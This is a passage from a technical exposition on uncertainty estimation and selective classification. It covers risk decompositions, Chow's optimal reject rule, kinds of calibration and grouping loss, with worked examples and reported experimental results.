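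The bound is exact for (0.5, 0.5, 0), whose entropy is 1 bit and whose error probability is 0.5. For (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), the bound is 0.69, while the true error probability is 0.4. With many classes, the bound can become useless. If the top class has probability 0.6 and a thousand others share the remaining 0.4 equally, the error probability is still 0.4, but the entropy is about 5 bits and the bound is about 2.5. Low entropy therefore guarantees that the best label has a low error probability, but one can infer little about that probability from high entropy.

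### The same split for other losses

The split into Bayes risk and excess risk also works for losses that evaluate probabilities. Kotelevskii and Panov (2024) use this split in *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification via Risk Decompositions for Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* to derive many existing uncertainty measures from one framework. They define the total risk as the expected loss of the network's output at $x$, which for zero-one loss is $1-\eta_{\hat y}(x)$.

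| Loss | Conditional Bayes risk | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| Log | $-\sum_k\eta_k\log\eta_k$ | $\sum_k\eta_k\log(\eta_k/\hat p_k)$ |
| Brier | $1-\sum_k\eta_k^2$ | $\sum_k(\eta_k-\hat p_k)^2$ |
| Zero-one | $1-\max_k\eta_k$ | $\max_k\eta_k-\eta_{\hat y}$ |

All three rows follow from one construction, in which each loss corresponds to a convex function $G$ of the class probabilities and the conditional Bayes risk is $-G(\eta)$. The excess risk is the vertical gap at $\eta$ between $G$ and the plane that touches it at $\hat p$, a quantity called a Bregman divergence. If $G$ is strictly convex, meaning curved everywhere, the plane touches it only at $\hat p$. The excess risk is then zero only when $\hat p = \eta$, which makes the loss strictly proper.

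For zero-one loss, $G(\eta)=\max_k\eta_k-1$, which is convex and made of flat pieces, one for each possible top class. A plane that touches a piece anywhere coincides with all of it, so the excess risk is zero whenever $\hat p$ and $\eta$ have the same top class. For the hazy vehicle with true probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the overconfident output (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) has an excess risk of 0.594 under log loss and 0.123 under Brier loss, but zero under zero-one loss, because its top class is still the most probable one.

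Zero-one loss is therefore proper but not strictly proper. The usual definition of a proper loss requires only that no output has a lower expected loss than the true probabilities, and zero-one loss satisfies it because the true probabilities always yield a best label. Hofman and colleagues distinguish proper from strictly proper losses, but Kotelevskii and Panov list zero-one loss with the strictly proper rules in their table. Schneider and colleagues write that accuracy on a single input is not a proper scoring rule, which is incorrect under the usual definition. The split into Bayes and excess risk does not depend on strictness.

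To estimate $1-\max_k\eta_k$, a network must be trained with a strictly proper loss such as cross-entropy, even if its users care about zero-one loss. Minimising zero-one loss would train the network to find the most probable class but not its probability. This could produce a Bayes classifier whose MSP was 0.98 on every input, which would be useless for ranking them. Squared error has a similar limitation when the target is a number. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) notes that it is lowest at the mean but leaves the rest of the distribution undetermined. Zero-one loss is also impractical for gradient descent, because a small change in the logits usually leaves the label, and therefore the loss, unchanged.

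### Estimating the two parts with an ensemble

A single network provides no separate estimate of its excess risk, because using its output $\hat p$ in place of the true probabilities always makes the estimated excess risk zero. Kotelevskii and Panov instead use an ensemble of networks with the same design but different random starting weights. They replace the true probabilities with each member's output in turn, or with the average output, and combine these choices into several estimates of each risk.

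In one version for zero-one loss, the estimated Bayes risk is the average of 1−MSP over the members, and the estimated total risk is 1−MSP for their average output. If two members output (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.1, 0.9, 0), each has a 1−MSP of 0.1, but their average is (0.5, 0.5, 0). The estimated total risk is therefore 0.5, of which 0.1 is Bayes risk and 0.4 is excess risk. If the second member outputs (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) instead, both members favour the first class. The estimated total and Bayes risks are then both 0.25, so the excess risk is zero even though the members' probabilities differ.

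Kotelevskii and Panov tested the three risks with ensembles of 20 networks, using two network designs. They trained on the standard CIFAR datasets and on versions with some labels randomly swapped between pairs of classes. They also trained ensembles on CIFAR-10 in which six of the 20 networks each saw no examples of one class. For OOD detection, they used blurred images, images from the other CIFAR dataset and SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. The table gives their AUROCs in percent.

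| Training data | Inputs to detect | Bayes risk | Excess risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | errors | 94.5 | 94.7 | 94.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | errors | 86.5 | 82.9 | 86.8 |
| CIFAR-10, classes missing | errors | 93.7 | 83.2 | 91.1 |
| CIFAR-10, noisy labels | errors | 81.0 | 74.4 | 81.0 |
| CIFAR-100, noisy labels | errors | 82.6 | 72.3 | 82.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | blurred CIFAR-10 | 84.4 | 87.8 | 85.9 |
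| CIFAR-10 | blurred CIFAR-100 | 94.5 | 95.7 | 95.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 91.1 | 90.1 | 90.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 94.5 | 93.3 | 94.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | blurred CIFAR-10 | 88.0 | 85.4 | 90.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | blurred CIFAR-100 | 71.4 | 77.6 | 74.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 79.4 | 72.7 | 79.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 84.9 | 74.0 | 84.6 |

These figures average over cases in which the network was trained on the same loss that defines the score. Kotelevskii and Panov trained no network on zero-one loss, so the figures do not test $1-\max_k\eta_k$ itself. The zero-one scores appear only in their averages for mismatched losses, which also include several other scores. In those averages, the AUROC for detecting errors was 0.2 to 1.5 points lower than in the table for the Bayes risk and 2 to 12 points lower for the excess risk.

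The derivation favours the total risk for detecting errors because it is the network's actual error probability. The total risk scores highest on the two standard datasets, but only narrowly. It ties with the Bayes risk or falls just behind when labels are noisy, and is 2.6 points behind when some members lack a class. These results are consistent with the derivation, which concerns the true risks rather than estimates of them. In the missing-class case, members disagree partly because some cannot recognise a class that the rest recognise well, so disagreement is a poor sign that the ensemble as a whole is wrong.

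For OOD detection, Kotelevskii and Panov expected the excess risk to do well and the Bayes risk to fail, because a model should lack knowledge about unfamiliar inputs. This held for blurred images of the training classes. For sharp images from other datasets, the Bayes risk did better, by 11 points for CIFAR-100 against SVHN. They suggest that the estimate of the excess risk fails there because an image of an unknown class has no well-defined class probabilities. That doesn't explain every result, since the excess risk was also the best score for detecting blurred CIFAR-100 images with a CIFAR-10 ensemble, and those images show unknown classes too. The total risk was within 3.5 points of the best score in every comparison, and Kotelevskii and Panov recommend it when the kind of input is unknown.

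Kotelevskii, Kondratyev and colleagues published a later version of this work in *From Risk to Uncertainty* (2025). *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) divides the Bayes risk further for cases where the predictor cannot observe the user's intent.

The choice of loss also affects how well the excess risk detects OOD inputs. Hofman and colleagues compared its log, Brier and zero-one versions using ensembles of five networks trained on CIFAR-10. Across three OOD datasets, the AUROC was 86% to 87% for the log version and 76% to 78% for the zero-one version. The zero-one version is zero whenever all members agree on the top class, so it cannot detect unfamiliar images that change the members' probabilities but not their top class. But it did best in active learning, where a system chooses which examples a human should label next. Hofman and colleagues attribute this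 to its selecting examples on which the members disagree about the label.

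## Why rejecting the inputs of highest conditional risk is optimal

A system that may reject inputs has to decide whether to label each input and, if so, which label to give. C. K. Chow worked out the best way to make both decisions while studying machines that read magnetic-ink numerals on cheques and other business documents. Such a machine could pass an unclear character to a person instead of guessing. Chow published the rule in 1957 and analysed it further in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprinted both papers.

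For example, a Bayes classifier might receive four equally common kinds of road photograph. The most probable class has a probability of 0.95 in clear photographs, 0.90 in rainy ones, 0.70 in dim ones and 0.55 in foggy ones, so the conditional Bayes risks are 0.05, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.45. If the classifier labels every photograph, it is wrong 22.5% of the time. Its error rate on the photographs it accepts falls to 15% if it rejects the foggy ones, and to 7.5% if it also rejects the dim ones.

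### Chow's rule

Under zero-one loss, giving an input $x$ its most probable label has an expected cost of $1-\max_k\eta_k(x)$. Let a rejection cost $c$, whatever the input. The choice made at one input has no effect on the cost at any other, so the cheapest policy overall takes the cheaper action at every input:

$$\text{reject } x \quad\text{exactly when}\quad 1-\max_k \eta_k(x) > c .$$

If the two costs are equal, either action will do.

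With $c=0.2$, the system should accept the clear and rainy photographs and reject the others, for an average loss of (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.2 + 0.2)/4 = 0.1375. Also accepting the dim photographs would raise the average loss to 0.1625, as would rejecting the rainy ones. The average loss is 0.225 if the system accepts everything and 0.2 if it rejects everything.

The number $c$ measures the cost of a rejection relative to that of an error. If an error costs $W_e$, a rejection $W_r$ and a correct label $W_c$, the same comparison gives

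$$c = \frac{W_r - W_c}{W_e - W_c}.$$

For example, $c$ is 0.2 if a misread cheque costs $50 to fix, a manual check costs $10 and a correct reading costs nothing. In the 1957 paper that Agrawala reprinted, Chow also allows a different cost for each kind of misreading, because reading a four as an asterisk may do less harm than reading it as a nine. With these costs, the system compares the rejection cost with the lowest expected cost of any label.

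If $c$ is above $1-1/K$, the system never rejects an input, because the largest of $K$ class probabilities is at least $1/K$ and so the conditional Bayes risk is at most $1-1/K$. This limit is 1/2 for two classes and 2/3 for three, such as car, truck and bus. When all three are equally likely, a guess has an expected loss of 2/3, which is still lower than the loss from rejecting if $c = 0.7$.

### Computing the error rate from the rejection rate

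Let $\rho(c)$ be the share of inputs that the rule rejects at cost $c$, and $E(c)$ the share that it accepts and mislabels. Because $E(c)$ is a share of all inputs, the selective risk is $E(c)/(1-\rho(c))$.

As the cost rises from $s$ to $s+ds$, the rule begins to accept the inputs whose conditional risk lies between these two values. It mislabels a fraction $s$ of them, so the error rate grows by $s$ times the fall in the rejection rate. Adding up these steps from zero gives the relation that Chow derived in 1970:

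$$E(c) = -\int_0^c s\, d\rho(s).$$

In the example, $\rho$ falls by 0.25 at each of the four risks. At $c=0.35$, the rule accepts all but the foggy photographs, so $E$ is (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.30)/4 = 0.1125. Dividing by the coverage of 0.75 gives the selective risk of 15% found earlier.

By the same relation, the graph of $E$ against $\rho$ has slope $-c$, so rejecting inputs at the cut-off removes $c$ errors per rejection. Returns diminish because the riskiest inputs are rejected first. Every 100 rejections remove 45 errors among the foggy photographs, 30 among the dim ones, 10 among the rainy ones and 5 among the clear ones.

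Chow works out an example in which the risk varies continuously. Each input is a number from one of two equally common classes, which have normal distributions with different means and the same spread. The rule rejects any number within a certain distance of the midpoint between the two means. If the means are two standard deviations apart, Chow's formulas give an error rate of 15.9% without rejection. At $c=0.2$, the system rejects 33% of inputs and mislabels 4.5% of all inputs. At $c=0.1$, it rejects 52% and mislabels 1.8%. Rejecting the first third of the inputs therefore removes about 11 percentage points of error, while rejecting the next fifth removes less than 3.

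The cut-off $c$ also limits the selective risk and the rejection rate. Every accepted input has a conditional risk of at most $c$, so the selective risk can't exceed $c$. Every rejected input has a conditional risk above $c$, so the rejection rate is at most $R^*/c$, where $R^*$ is the Bayes error. Hellman and Raviv derive the bound on the rejection rate for two classes, but the same reasoning holds for any number of classes. For the four kinds of photograph at $c=0.4$, the bound is 0.225/0.4, or 56%, while the rule rejects 25%.

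Chow saw that the relation between error and rejection makes it possible to estimate the error rate from unlabelled inputs, by running the rule at many thresholds and counting the rejections at each. When a network's outputs are used in place of the true probabilities, the estimate at full coverage is the average of 1−MSP.

Such an estimate is only as accurate as the probabilities used to compute it. In a 1972 paper, Fukunaga and Kessell tried the method on normal distributions whose parameters they had to estimate from data, and it gave error rates that were too low.

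### Three formulations with the same solution

Designers cannot always assign a loss to rejection, because the harm from a wrong label and the burden of a rejection may be measured in different units, such as missed diagnoses and hours of a doctor's time. Franc and colleagues therefore compare Chow's formulation with two others that don't require this loss. In the bounded-improvement model, which they credit to a 2005 paper by Pietraszek, the designer sets a maximum selective risk and the system accepts as many inputs as it can. In the bounded-coverage model, the designer sets a minimum coverage and the system makes the selective risk as low as possible.

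Franc and colleagues prove that the same kind of policy is optimal in all three formulations. The system labels inputs with the Bayes classifier, accepts those whose conditional risk is below a cut-off and rejects those above it. Only the cut-off depends on the formulation. Chow had already minimised the error rate for a given rejection rate in 1957, which is the bounded-coverage problem under zero-one loss, although Franc and colleagues write that they know of no earlier formal definition of the bounded-coverage model.

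The result follows from an exchange argument. If a policy accepts some inputs of risk $b$ while rejecting some of lower risk $a$, it can instead reject a small share $\delta$ of all inputs from the first group and accept an equal share from the second. Coverage stays the same, and the share of inputs that the system accepts and mislabels falls by $\delta(b-a)$. For instance, a system that rejects only the dim photographs has a selective risk of (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.45)/3, or 20%. Rejecting the foggy ones instead lowers it to 15%.

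The exchange improves the policy under every formulation:

- With a fixed rejection cost, the system pays as much for rejections as before and less for errors.
- With a minimum coverage, the coverage is unchanged and the selective risk is lower.
- With a maximum selective risk, the exchange brings the risk below the limit, so the system can accept a few more inputs.

An optimal policy must therefore accept inputs in order of increasing conditional risk. It must also give each accepted input its most probable label, since any other label raises the risk. Labels on rejected inputs don't affect the risk, so a classifier that differs from the Bayes classifier only on those inputs does just as well.

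The table applies each formulation to the four kinds of photograph.

| What the designer sets | Optimal policy | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection cost of 0.2 | accept clear and rainy | 50% | 7.5% |
| Selective risk of at most 10% | accept clear, rainy and 25% of dim | 56.25% | 10% |
| Coverage of at least 60% | accept clear, rainy and 40% of dim | 60% | 11.25% |

In the second and third rows, accepting every dim photograph would exceed the risk limit or accept more photographs than the designer asked for, and rejecting them all would leave too few accepted. The system therefore accepts dim photographs at random with the stated probability. In the second row, the cut-off is at a risk of 0.30, three times the limit. This is allowed because the limit applies to the average risk over accepted photographs, and the clear ones have a low enough risk to keep that average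 within the limit when some dim ones are accepted.

Randomisation matters only when a noticeable share of inputs has a risk exactly at the cut-off. Chow gives an extreme case, in which two classes overlap in one region that contains 37.5% of inputs, all with an error probability of 1/3. A threshold alone must either accept the whole region and mislabel 12.5% of all inputs, or reject the whole region and mislabel none. Rejecting inputs at random within the region can achieve any mixture of these two results. Randomisation is unnecessary when each rejection carries a fixed loss, because accepting and rejecting an input at the cut-off then have the same expected loss.

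### Any score that preserves the order will do

The exchange argument works for any labels, not just those of the Bayes classifier. Franc and colleagues prove that, for any fixed classifier, the optimal policy applies the cut-off to the expected loss of the classifier's label. Under zero-one loss, this expected loss is the network's error probability, $r(x)=1-\eta_{\hat y}(x)$, rather than the conditional Bayes risk.

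Rejecting the inputs with the highest conditional Bayes risk can lower a network's error rate much less than rejecting the inputs it mislabels most often. Suppose a network mislabels 92% of rainy photographs and has an overall error rate of 43%. Rejecting the rainy photographs lowers the error rate on the rest to 26.7%, while rejecting the foggy ones, which have the highest conditional Bayes risk, lowers it only to 42.3%.

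To apply the cut-off, the system needs only the order of the risks, not their values. Franc and colleagues define a proper uncertainty score as any function $s$ for which

$$r(x) < r(x') \;\Rightarrow\; s(x) < s(x').$$

A proper score must give a higher value to the input with higher conditional risk whenever two inputs differ in risk, but it may also separate inputs of equal risk. If the network's outputs are the true probabilities, 1−MSP is a proper score, and so is $-\log$ MSP or any other strictly decreasing function of the MSP. Proper scores in this sense are unrelated to proper scoring rules.

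The probabilities can be wrong without changing which inputs are rejected, as long as their order is right and the fraction to reject is fixed. Suppose a network picks the best label for every photograph but is overconfident, with MSPs of 0.99, 0.97, 0.85 and 0.65 for the clear, rainy, dim and foggy ones. Rejecting the half with the lowest MSPs still gives a selective risk of 7.5%, because the order is right. But the average 1−MSP is 13.5%, well below the true error rate of 22.5%. Chow's rule with $c=0.2$ would also accept the dim photographs, because their 1−MSP is only 0.15, and the average cost would rise from 0.1375 to 0.1625. If only the order is reliable, the threshold has to be set another way, such as by measuring errors on a labelled sample, as Geifman and El-Yaniv do.

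Inaccurate probabilities do more harm when they change how the inputs are ranked. Suppose the network labels the clear and dim photographs "car" and the other two kinds "truck", and its only inaccurate MSP is 0.92 for the dim ones. Rejecting the half with the lowest MSP now removes the rainy and foggy photographs, and the selective risk is 17.5% instead of 7.5%.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. In this example, accepting cars above 0.93 and trucks above 0.85 restores the optimal decisions. The paper reports that its method has advantages for classifying remote-sensing images that combine data from several sensors. However, separate thresholds cannot correct a wrong ranking among inputs with the same predicted label.

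### The same ranking from the Neyman–Pearson lemma

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, derive this ranking by treating acceptance as a statistical test of the hypothesis that the classifier's label is correct against the alternative that it is wrong. Let $p_c(x)$ be the density of inputs that the classifier labels correctly, and $p_w(x)$ the density of those it labels wrongly. The Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933) shows that, among tests that reject a given share of the correctly labeled inputs, the test that accepts wherever $p_c(x)/p_w(x)$ is above a threshold accepts the fewest wrongly labeled ones.

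Bayes' rule links this ratio to the error probability. Let $a$ be the classifier's overall accuracy and $g(x)$ the probability that its label at $x$ is correct. If $p(x)$ is the density of all inputs, then $p_c = g\,p/a$ and $p_w = (1-g)\,p/(1-a)$, so

$$\frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)} = \frac{1-a}{a}\cdot\frac{g(x)}{1-g(x)} .$$

The first factor is the same for every input, and the second rises with $g(x)$. Ranking by the ratio is therefore the same as ranking by the probability of being correct. For the four kinds of photograph, $a$ is 0.775:

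| Photographs | Probability correct | Share of all correct labels | Share of all errors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.95 | 30.6% | 5.6% | 5.52 |
| Rainy | 0.90 | 29.0% | 11.1% | 2.61 |
| Dim | 0.70 | 22.6% | 33.3% | 0.68 |
| Foggy | 0.55 | 17.7% | 50.0% | 0.35 |

The lemma compares tests that reject the same share of correct cases, while selective classification usually compares policies with the same coverage. The best policy is the same either way, because a policy with equal coverage and lower selective risk would accept more correct labels and fewer wrong ones, which the lemma shows is impossible.

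Heng and Soh conclude that the MSP is an optimal score if, for every input, it equals the probability that the predicted label is correct. The network's outputs for the other classes may be wrong. The condition is stronger than necessary, because any score that ranks inputs in the same order as this probability is just as good. It is also stricter than confidence calibration, which requires the MSP to match the probability only on average among inputs with the same MSP.

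Heng and Soh extend the result to the gap between the two largest logits, $z_{(1)}-z_{(2)}$, on the assumption that all remaining classes together are much less probable than the second. With only two classes, the extension is exact, because

$$\text{MSP} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_{(1)}-z_{(2)})}},$$

which rises with the gap. With more classes it is an approximation. The outputs (0.700, 0.300, 0) have a higher MSP than (0.699, 0.299, 0.002), but their logit gap is slightly smaller.

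### An optimal score can still be far from perfect

A proper uncertainty score gives the lowest selective risk at every coverage, but that risk may still be high. For the four kinds of photograph, rejecting the foggy ones removes half of all errors and 18% of the correct labels. Rejecting both the foggy and the dim ones removes 83% of the errors and 40% of the correct labels. The AUROC of this optimal score is only about 0.75. The score cannot distinguish a foggy photograph with a correct label from one with a wrong label, and neither can any other score that uses only the same information.

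The AURC supports the same conclusion. Franc and colleagues interpret it as the expected selective risk for a target coverage chosen uniformly at random. It is 0.106 for the optimal score and 0.225 for random rejection. A score based on knowledge of which labels were wrong would reach 0.027.

Geist and Wilkinson (1992), in *OCR Error Rate Versus Rejection Rate for Isolated Handprint Characters*, compared dozens of systems for reading handwritten digits. They define an ideal system as one that gives an ambiguous character its most probable label, with a confidence equal to the probability that the label is correct. They point out that even this system will reject some correct labels if the test contains ambiguous characters. In nearly all the real systems, the share of errors among newly rejected digits fell steadily as the rejection rate rose, and the paper calls this process inherently inefficient.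 Chow's relation implies that an optimal system would also show diminishing returns, so the pattern alone does not mean that the rejections were poorly chosen.

A comparison with a human reader is better evidence that the systems could improve. One author read the first 10,000 digits and marked 1.22% as ambiguous. The error rate on the rest was 0.35%, less than a quarter of the lowest rate any system achieved when rejecting the same share. The comparison involves only one reader, and it does not show how much of the difference came from better labeling and how much from better choices of which digits to reject.

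Geist and Wilkinson also describe how a system can appear to reject perfectly by deliberately mislabelling every character it is unsure of, so that every early rejection removes an error. One entrant had done this by assigning an illegal character to 90% of the digits it rejected. If the classifier in the example deliberately mislabelled every foggy photograph, its error rate at full coverage would rise from 22.5% to 36.25%, and its selective risk would be no lower at any coverage, but the AUROC for detecting its errors would rise from 0.75 to 0.91.

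## What calibration must mean for the argument to hold

Chow's rule is optimal when it uses the true class probabilities, η(x), but a trained network provides only estimates, p̂(x). Calibration requires these estimates to match the true probabilities on average over groups of inputs, but not necessarily at every input. What it guarantees depends on how the inputs are grouped.

| Condition | Requirement | What it guarantees |
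|---|---|---|
| Exact probabilities | $\hat p(x)=\eta(x)$ at every input | 1−MSP is the conditional Bayes risk, and Chow's rule is the best of all rules |
| Full calibration | $P(Y=k \mid \hat p(X)=q)=q_k$ for every class $k$ and output $q$ | 1−MSP is the lowest error probability, and Chow's rule is the best, among rules that use only the output vector |
| Confidence calibration | $P(Y=\hat y(X) \mid \text{MSP}=s)=s$ for every $s$ | 1−MSP is the average error rate of the network's labels at each MSP |

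Each condition implies the one below it. If the outputs are exact, averaging η(x) over the inputs with output $q$ gives $q$. If the network is fully calibrated, then for each output whose largest entry is $s$, the network's label is right for a fraction $s$ of the inputs with that output. The label is therefore right for a fraction $s$ of all inputs whose MSP is $s$.

*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists joint, canonical and strong calibration as other names for full calibration, and top-label calibration as another name for confidence calibration. Some writers suggest that calibrated outputs match or approximate the true class probabilities, which calibration alone does not ensure. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) collect examples from a textbook, an encyclopedia article and research papers in *Beyond calibration*.

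### Full calibration makes the top class the best choice

Suppose a rule uses only the network's output vector $q$ and assigns class $k$. Under full calibration, its error probability among the inputs with that output is

$$P(Y\neq k \mid \hat p(X)=q) = 1-q_k .$$

The expected loss from predicting class $k$ is smallest for the class with the largest $q_k$, where it equals 1−MSP. Chow's rule, with the network's outputs in place of the true probabilities, therefore minimizes expected loss when choosing between labelling and rejecting.

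The same argument works for other losses, because the expected loss of an action $a$ among these inputs is $\sum_k q_k\,\ell(a,k)$. *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (2024) states that a decision maker with any cost function can treat fully calibrated outputs as the true probabilities on average. In *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) prove conversely that the network is fully calibrated if its outputs predict the average loss correctly for every loss function and decision rule.

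The guarantee covers only rules that use the output vector, and the input itself may contain more information. Suppose a fully calibrated network gives the output (0.5, 0.5, 0) to a group of photographs, half of which clearly show cars and half of which clearly show trucks. Its 1−MSP is 0.5, but the conditional Bayes risk of each photograph is zero. In general, full calibration means that $q_k$ is the average of $\eta_k(x)$ over the inputs with output $q$. The average of a maximum is at least the maximum of the averages, so

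$$\mathbb{E}\big[1-\max_k \eta_k(X) \mid \hat p(X)=q\big] \;\le\; 1-\max_k q_k .$$

A fully calibrated network's 1−MSP can therefore overstate the average conditional Bayes risk in such a group but never understate it.

An extreme case is a network that ignores its input and always outputs the overall class frequencies, say (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). It is fully calibrated, because every input receives this output and the classes occur with these frequencies across all inputs. But every input has the same MSP, so the AUROC for detecting errors is 50% and the expected selective risk is 50% at every coverage. Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond temperature scaling*, give this as the reason to report other measures alongside calibration.

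Full calibration is also hard to verify. If a ten-class network rounds its probabilities to multiples of 0.1, it can produce 92,378 different output vectors but only ten different MSPs. The 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 are enough to check the accuracy at each MSP, but not the class frequencies for every vector. Zhao and colleagues note that the amount of data needed tends to grow exponentially with the number of classes. They propose a compromise called decision calibration, which requires predicted average losses to be correct only for decisions among a limited number of actions. The amount of data it needs grows only polynomially with the numbers of classes and actions.

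### Confidence calibration gives the right average error

If a network is confidence-calibrated, its predictions are wrong for a fraction $1-s$ of the inputs with MSP $s$. For any threshold on the MSP, the selective risk therefore equals the average of 1−MSP over the accepted inputs. A user can then predict the error rate without labelled examples, as Chow proposed, provided the network is still calibrated on the new inputs.

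Confidence calibration also justifies the threshold in a limited sense. Accepting the network's label at MSP $s$ has an expected loss of $1-s$, and rejecting has a loss of $c$. Chow's rule is therefore the best rule that uses only the MSP and never changes the network's label. Zhao and colleagues prove that confidence calibration is equivalent to their decision calibration for losses that assign 1 to an error and a fixed amount to a rejection. Their guarantee that no alternative does better covers only rules that would be optimal for some other rejection loss. These rules all either give the top label or reject, so the guarantee does not show whether a different label would be better.

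Confidence calibration alone does not make rejection by MSP Bayes-optimal. Suppose a network outputs (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) for car, truck and bus on every photograph, while the true frequencies are (0.4, 0.6, 0). The network always answers "car" with an MSP of 0.4 and is right 40% of the time, so it is confidence-calibrated. But "truck" would be right 60% of the time. If an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of 0.5, Chow's rule applied to the MSP rejects every photograph, for an average loss of 0.5. Labelling them all "truck" would reduce the average loss to 0.4.

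A stronger condition, classwise calibration, would detect this mistake. It requires that, for each class $k$, a fraction $v$ of the inputs with $\hat p_k(x)=v$ belong to class $k$. The network above fails, because it gives "truck" a probability of 0.3 when the true frequency is 0.6. Yet a network can satisfy both classwise and confidence calibration and still always choose the wrong label. Suppose it gives three outputs equally often:

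| Output (car, truck, bus) | True frequencies | Network's label | Best label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6, 0) | car | truck |
| (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) | (0, 0.4, 0.6) | truck | bus |
| (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | (0.6, 0, 0.4) | bus | car |

When the network gives "car" a probability of 0.3, the true frequency is 0 in one case and 0.6 in the other, which averages to 0.3. The averages also match the predicted probabilities for the other classes, and the top label is right 40% of the time in every row. Replacing each label with the most frequent true class in its row would raise the accuracy from 40% to 60%, but finding this out requires the class frequencies for each complete output vector, which neither kind of calibration checks.

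Confidence calibration is not enough for the argument even when there are only two classes. Suppose that among the inputs with an MSP of 0.7, the network labels half "car" and is always right, and labels the other half "truck" and is right 40% of the time. Its average accuracy is 70%, so it is confidence-calibrated, but it should label all of these inputs "car", because 60% of those it labels "truck" are cars. *Classifier Calibration* describes the different kinds of calibration as equivalent for two classes. That is true if confidence calibration refers to the probability of one fixed class, but not if it groups inputs by MSP regardless of their label.

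The kinds of calibration differ in trained networks too. Kull and colleagues adjusted a CIFAR-10 network with temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one constant. At the 1% level, a statistical test then did not reject confidence calibration (p = 0.017), but the same kind of test clearly rejected classwise calibration (p < 0.0001). The network's probabilities were too high for one class and too low for another at every probability level, and a single constant cannot correct both errors.

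### Inputs with the same score but different risks

Suppose a network gives the output (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) to two equally large groups of photographs. Its label, "car", is right for 95% of the first group and 65% of the second. The average accuracy is 80%, so the network is confidence-calibrated, and it is fully calibrated if trucks and buses are equally common among the errors. "Car" is the best label in both groups, so no classifier could be more accurate. But the MSP is the same for both groups, so if the system has to reject half the photographs, it does no better than choosing at random, with an expected selective risk of 20%. Rejecting the second group would lower the risk to 5%.

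The grouping loss measures this problem. Write $s$ for the MSP, $g(x)$ for the probability that the network's label is correct at $x$, and $\bar g(s)$ for the average of $g(x)$ among inputs with MSP $s$. Let $Z$ be 1 if the label is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The mean squared error of the MSP as a forecast of $Z$ has three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(s-Z)^2\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(s-\bar g(s))^2\big]}_{\text{calibration loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar g(s)-g(X))^2\big]}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[g(X)(1-g(X))\big]}_{\text{irreducible loss}} .$$

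For the two groups, the calibration loss is zero, the grouping loss is 0.15² = 0.0225, and the irreducible loss is 0.1375. Kull and Flach introduced this decomposition for strictly proper losses in 2015.

Recalibrating the MSP does not help, because it replaces each score with the accuracy measured at that score, so two inputs that shared a score before still share one afterwards. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that an invertible or perfect adjustment leaves the grouping loss unchanged, and that any other adjustment can only increase it, by merging scores that had different accuracies. This result covers adjustments that depend on the score alone. With more than two classes, temperature scaling also depends on the other logits, so it can change which inputs share an MSP.

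A network can easily have grouping loss. Its last layer computes the logits as weighted sums of internal features, so inputs with different features can get the same logits. If the true class probabilities depend on a combination of features that the last layer ignores, the network can give the same output to inputs with different risks of error.

### Grouping loss in trained networks

Nobody can compute the grouping loss directly, because $g(x)$ is unknown, but Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound. They sort test inputs into 15 bins by MSP. Using half the data, they train a decision tree on features from the network's second-to-last layer to divide each bin into regions with different accuracies. They then measure each region's accuracy on the other half. If a bin with an average accuracy of 70% splits into equal regions at 60% and 80%, for instance, the variance between regions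 is 0.01. They subtract the variance that small samples and the width of the bins would produce on their own. This method doesn't detect differences within a region, so the true grouping loss may be higher.

They applied the method to 27 image classifiers trained on ImageNet. The table gives results for three of them on ordinary test images, on images with heavy artificial snow, and on artistic renditions such as paintings, toys and tattoos. The last column is the grouping loss after they recalibrated the MSP on half of the same images.

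| Network | Test images | Accuracy | Calibration loss | Grouping loss, at least | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt Large | ordinary | 84.1% | 0.015 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| ConvNeXt Large | snow | 43.8% | 0.002 | 0.030 | 0.031 |
| ConvNeXt Large | renditions | 34.8% | 0.029 | 0.055 | 0.060 |
| ViT L-16 | ordinary | 79.7% | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| ViT L-16 | snow | 40.9% | 0.007 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
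| ViT L-16 | renditions | 27.4% | 0.096 | 0.044 | 0.043 |
| ResNet-18 | ordinary | 69.8% | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| ResNet-18 | snow | 10.5% | 0.088 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| ResNet-18 | renditions | 20.4% | 0.057 | 0.010 | 0.009 |

On ordinary images, the estimate was at most 0.003 for all 27 networks. This suggests but does not prove that the grouping loss is small, because the estimate is only a lower bound. On the renditions, the recalibrated ConvNeXt Large had a grouping loss of at least 0.060. The square root of 0.060 is about 0.24, so among images with similar scores, the probability of a correct label varies by roughly 24 percentage points around the average. Recalibration reduced the calibration loss to nearly zero on all three kinds of image but left the grouping loss almost unchanged.

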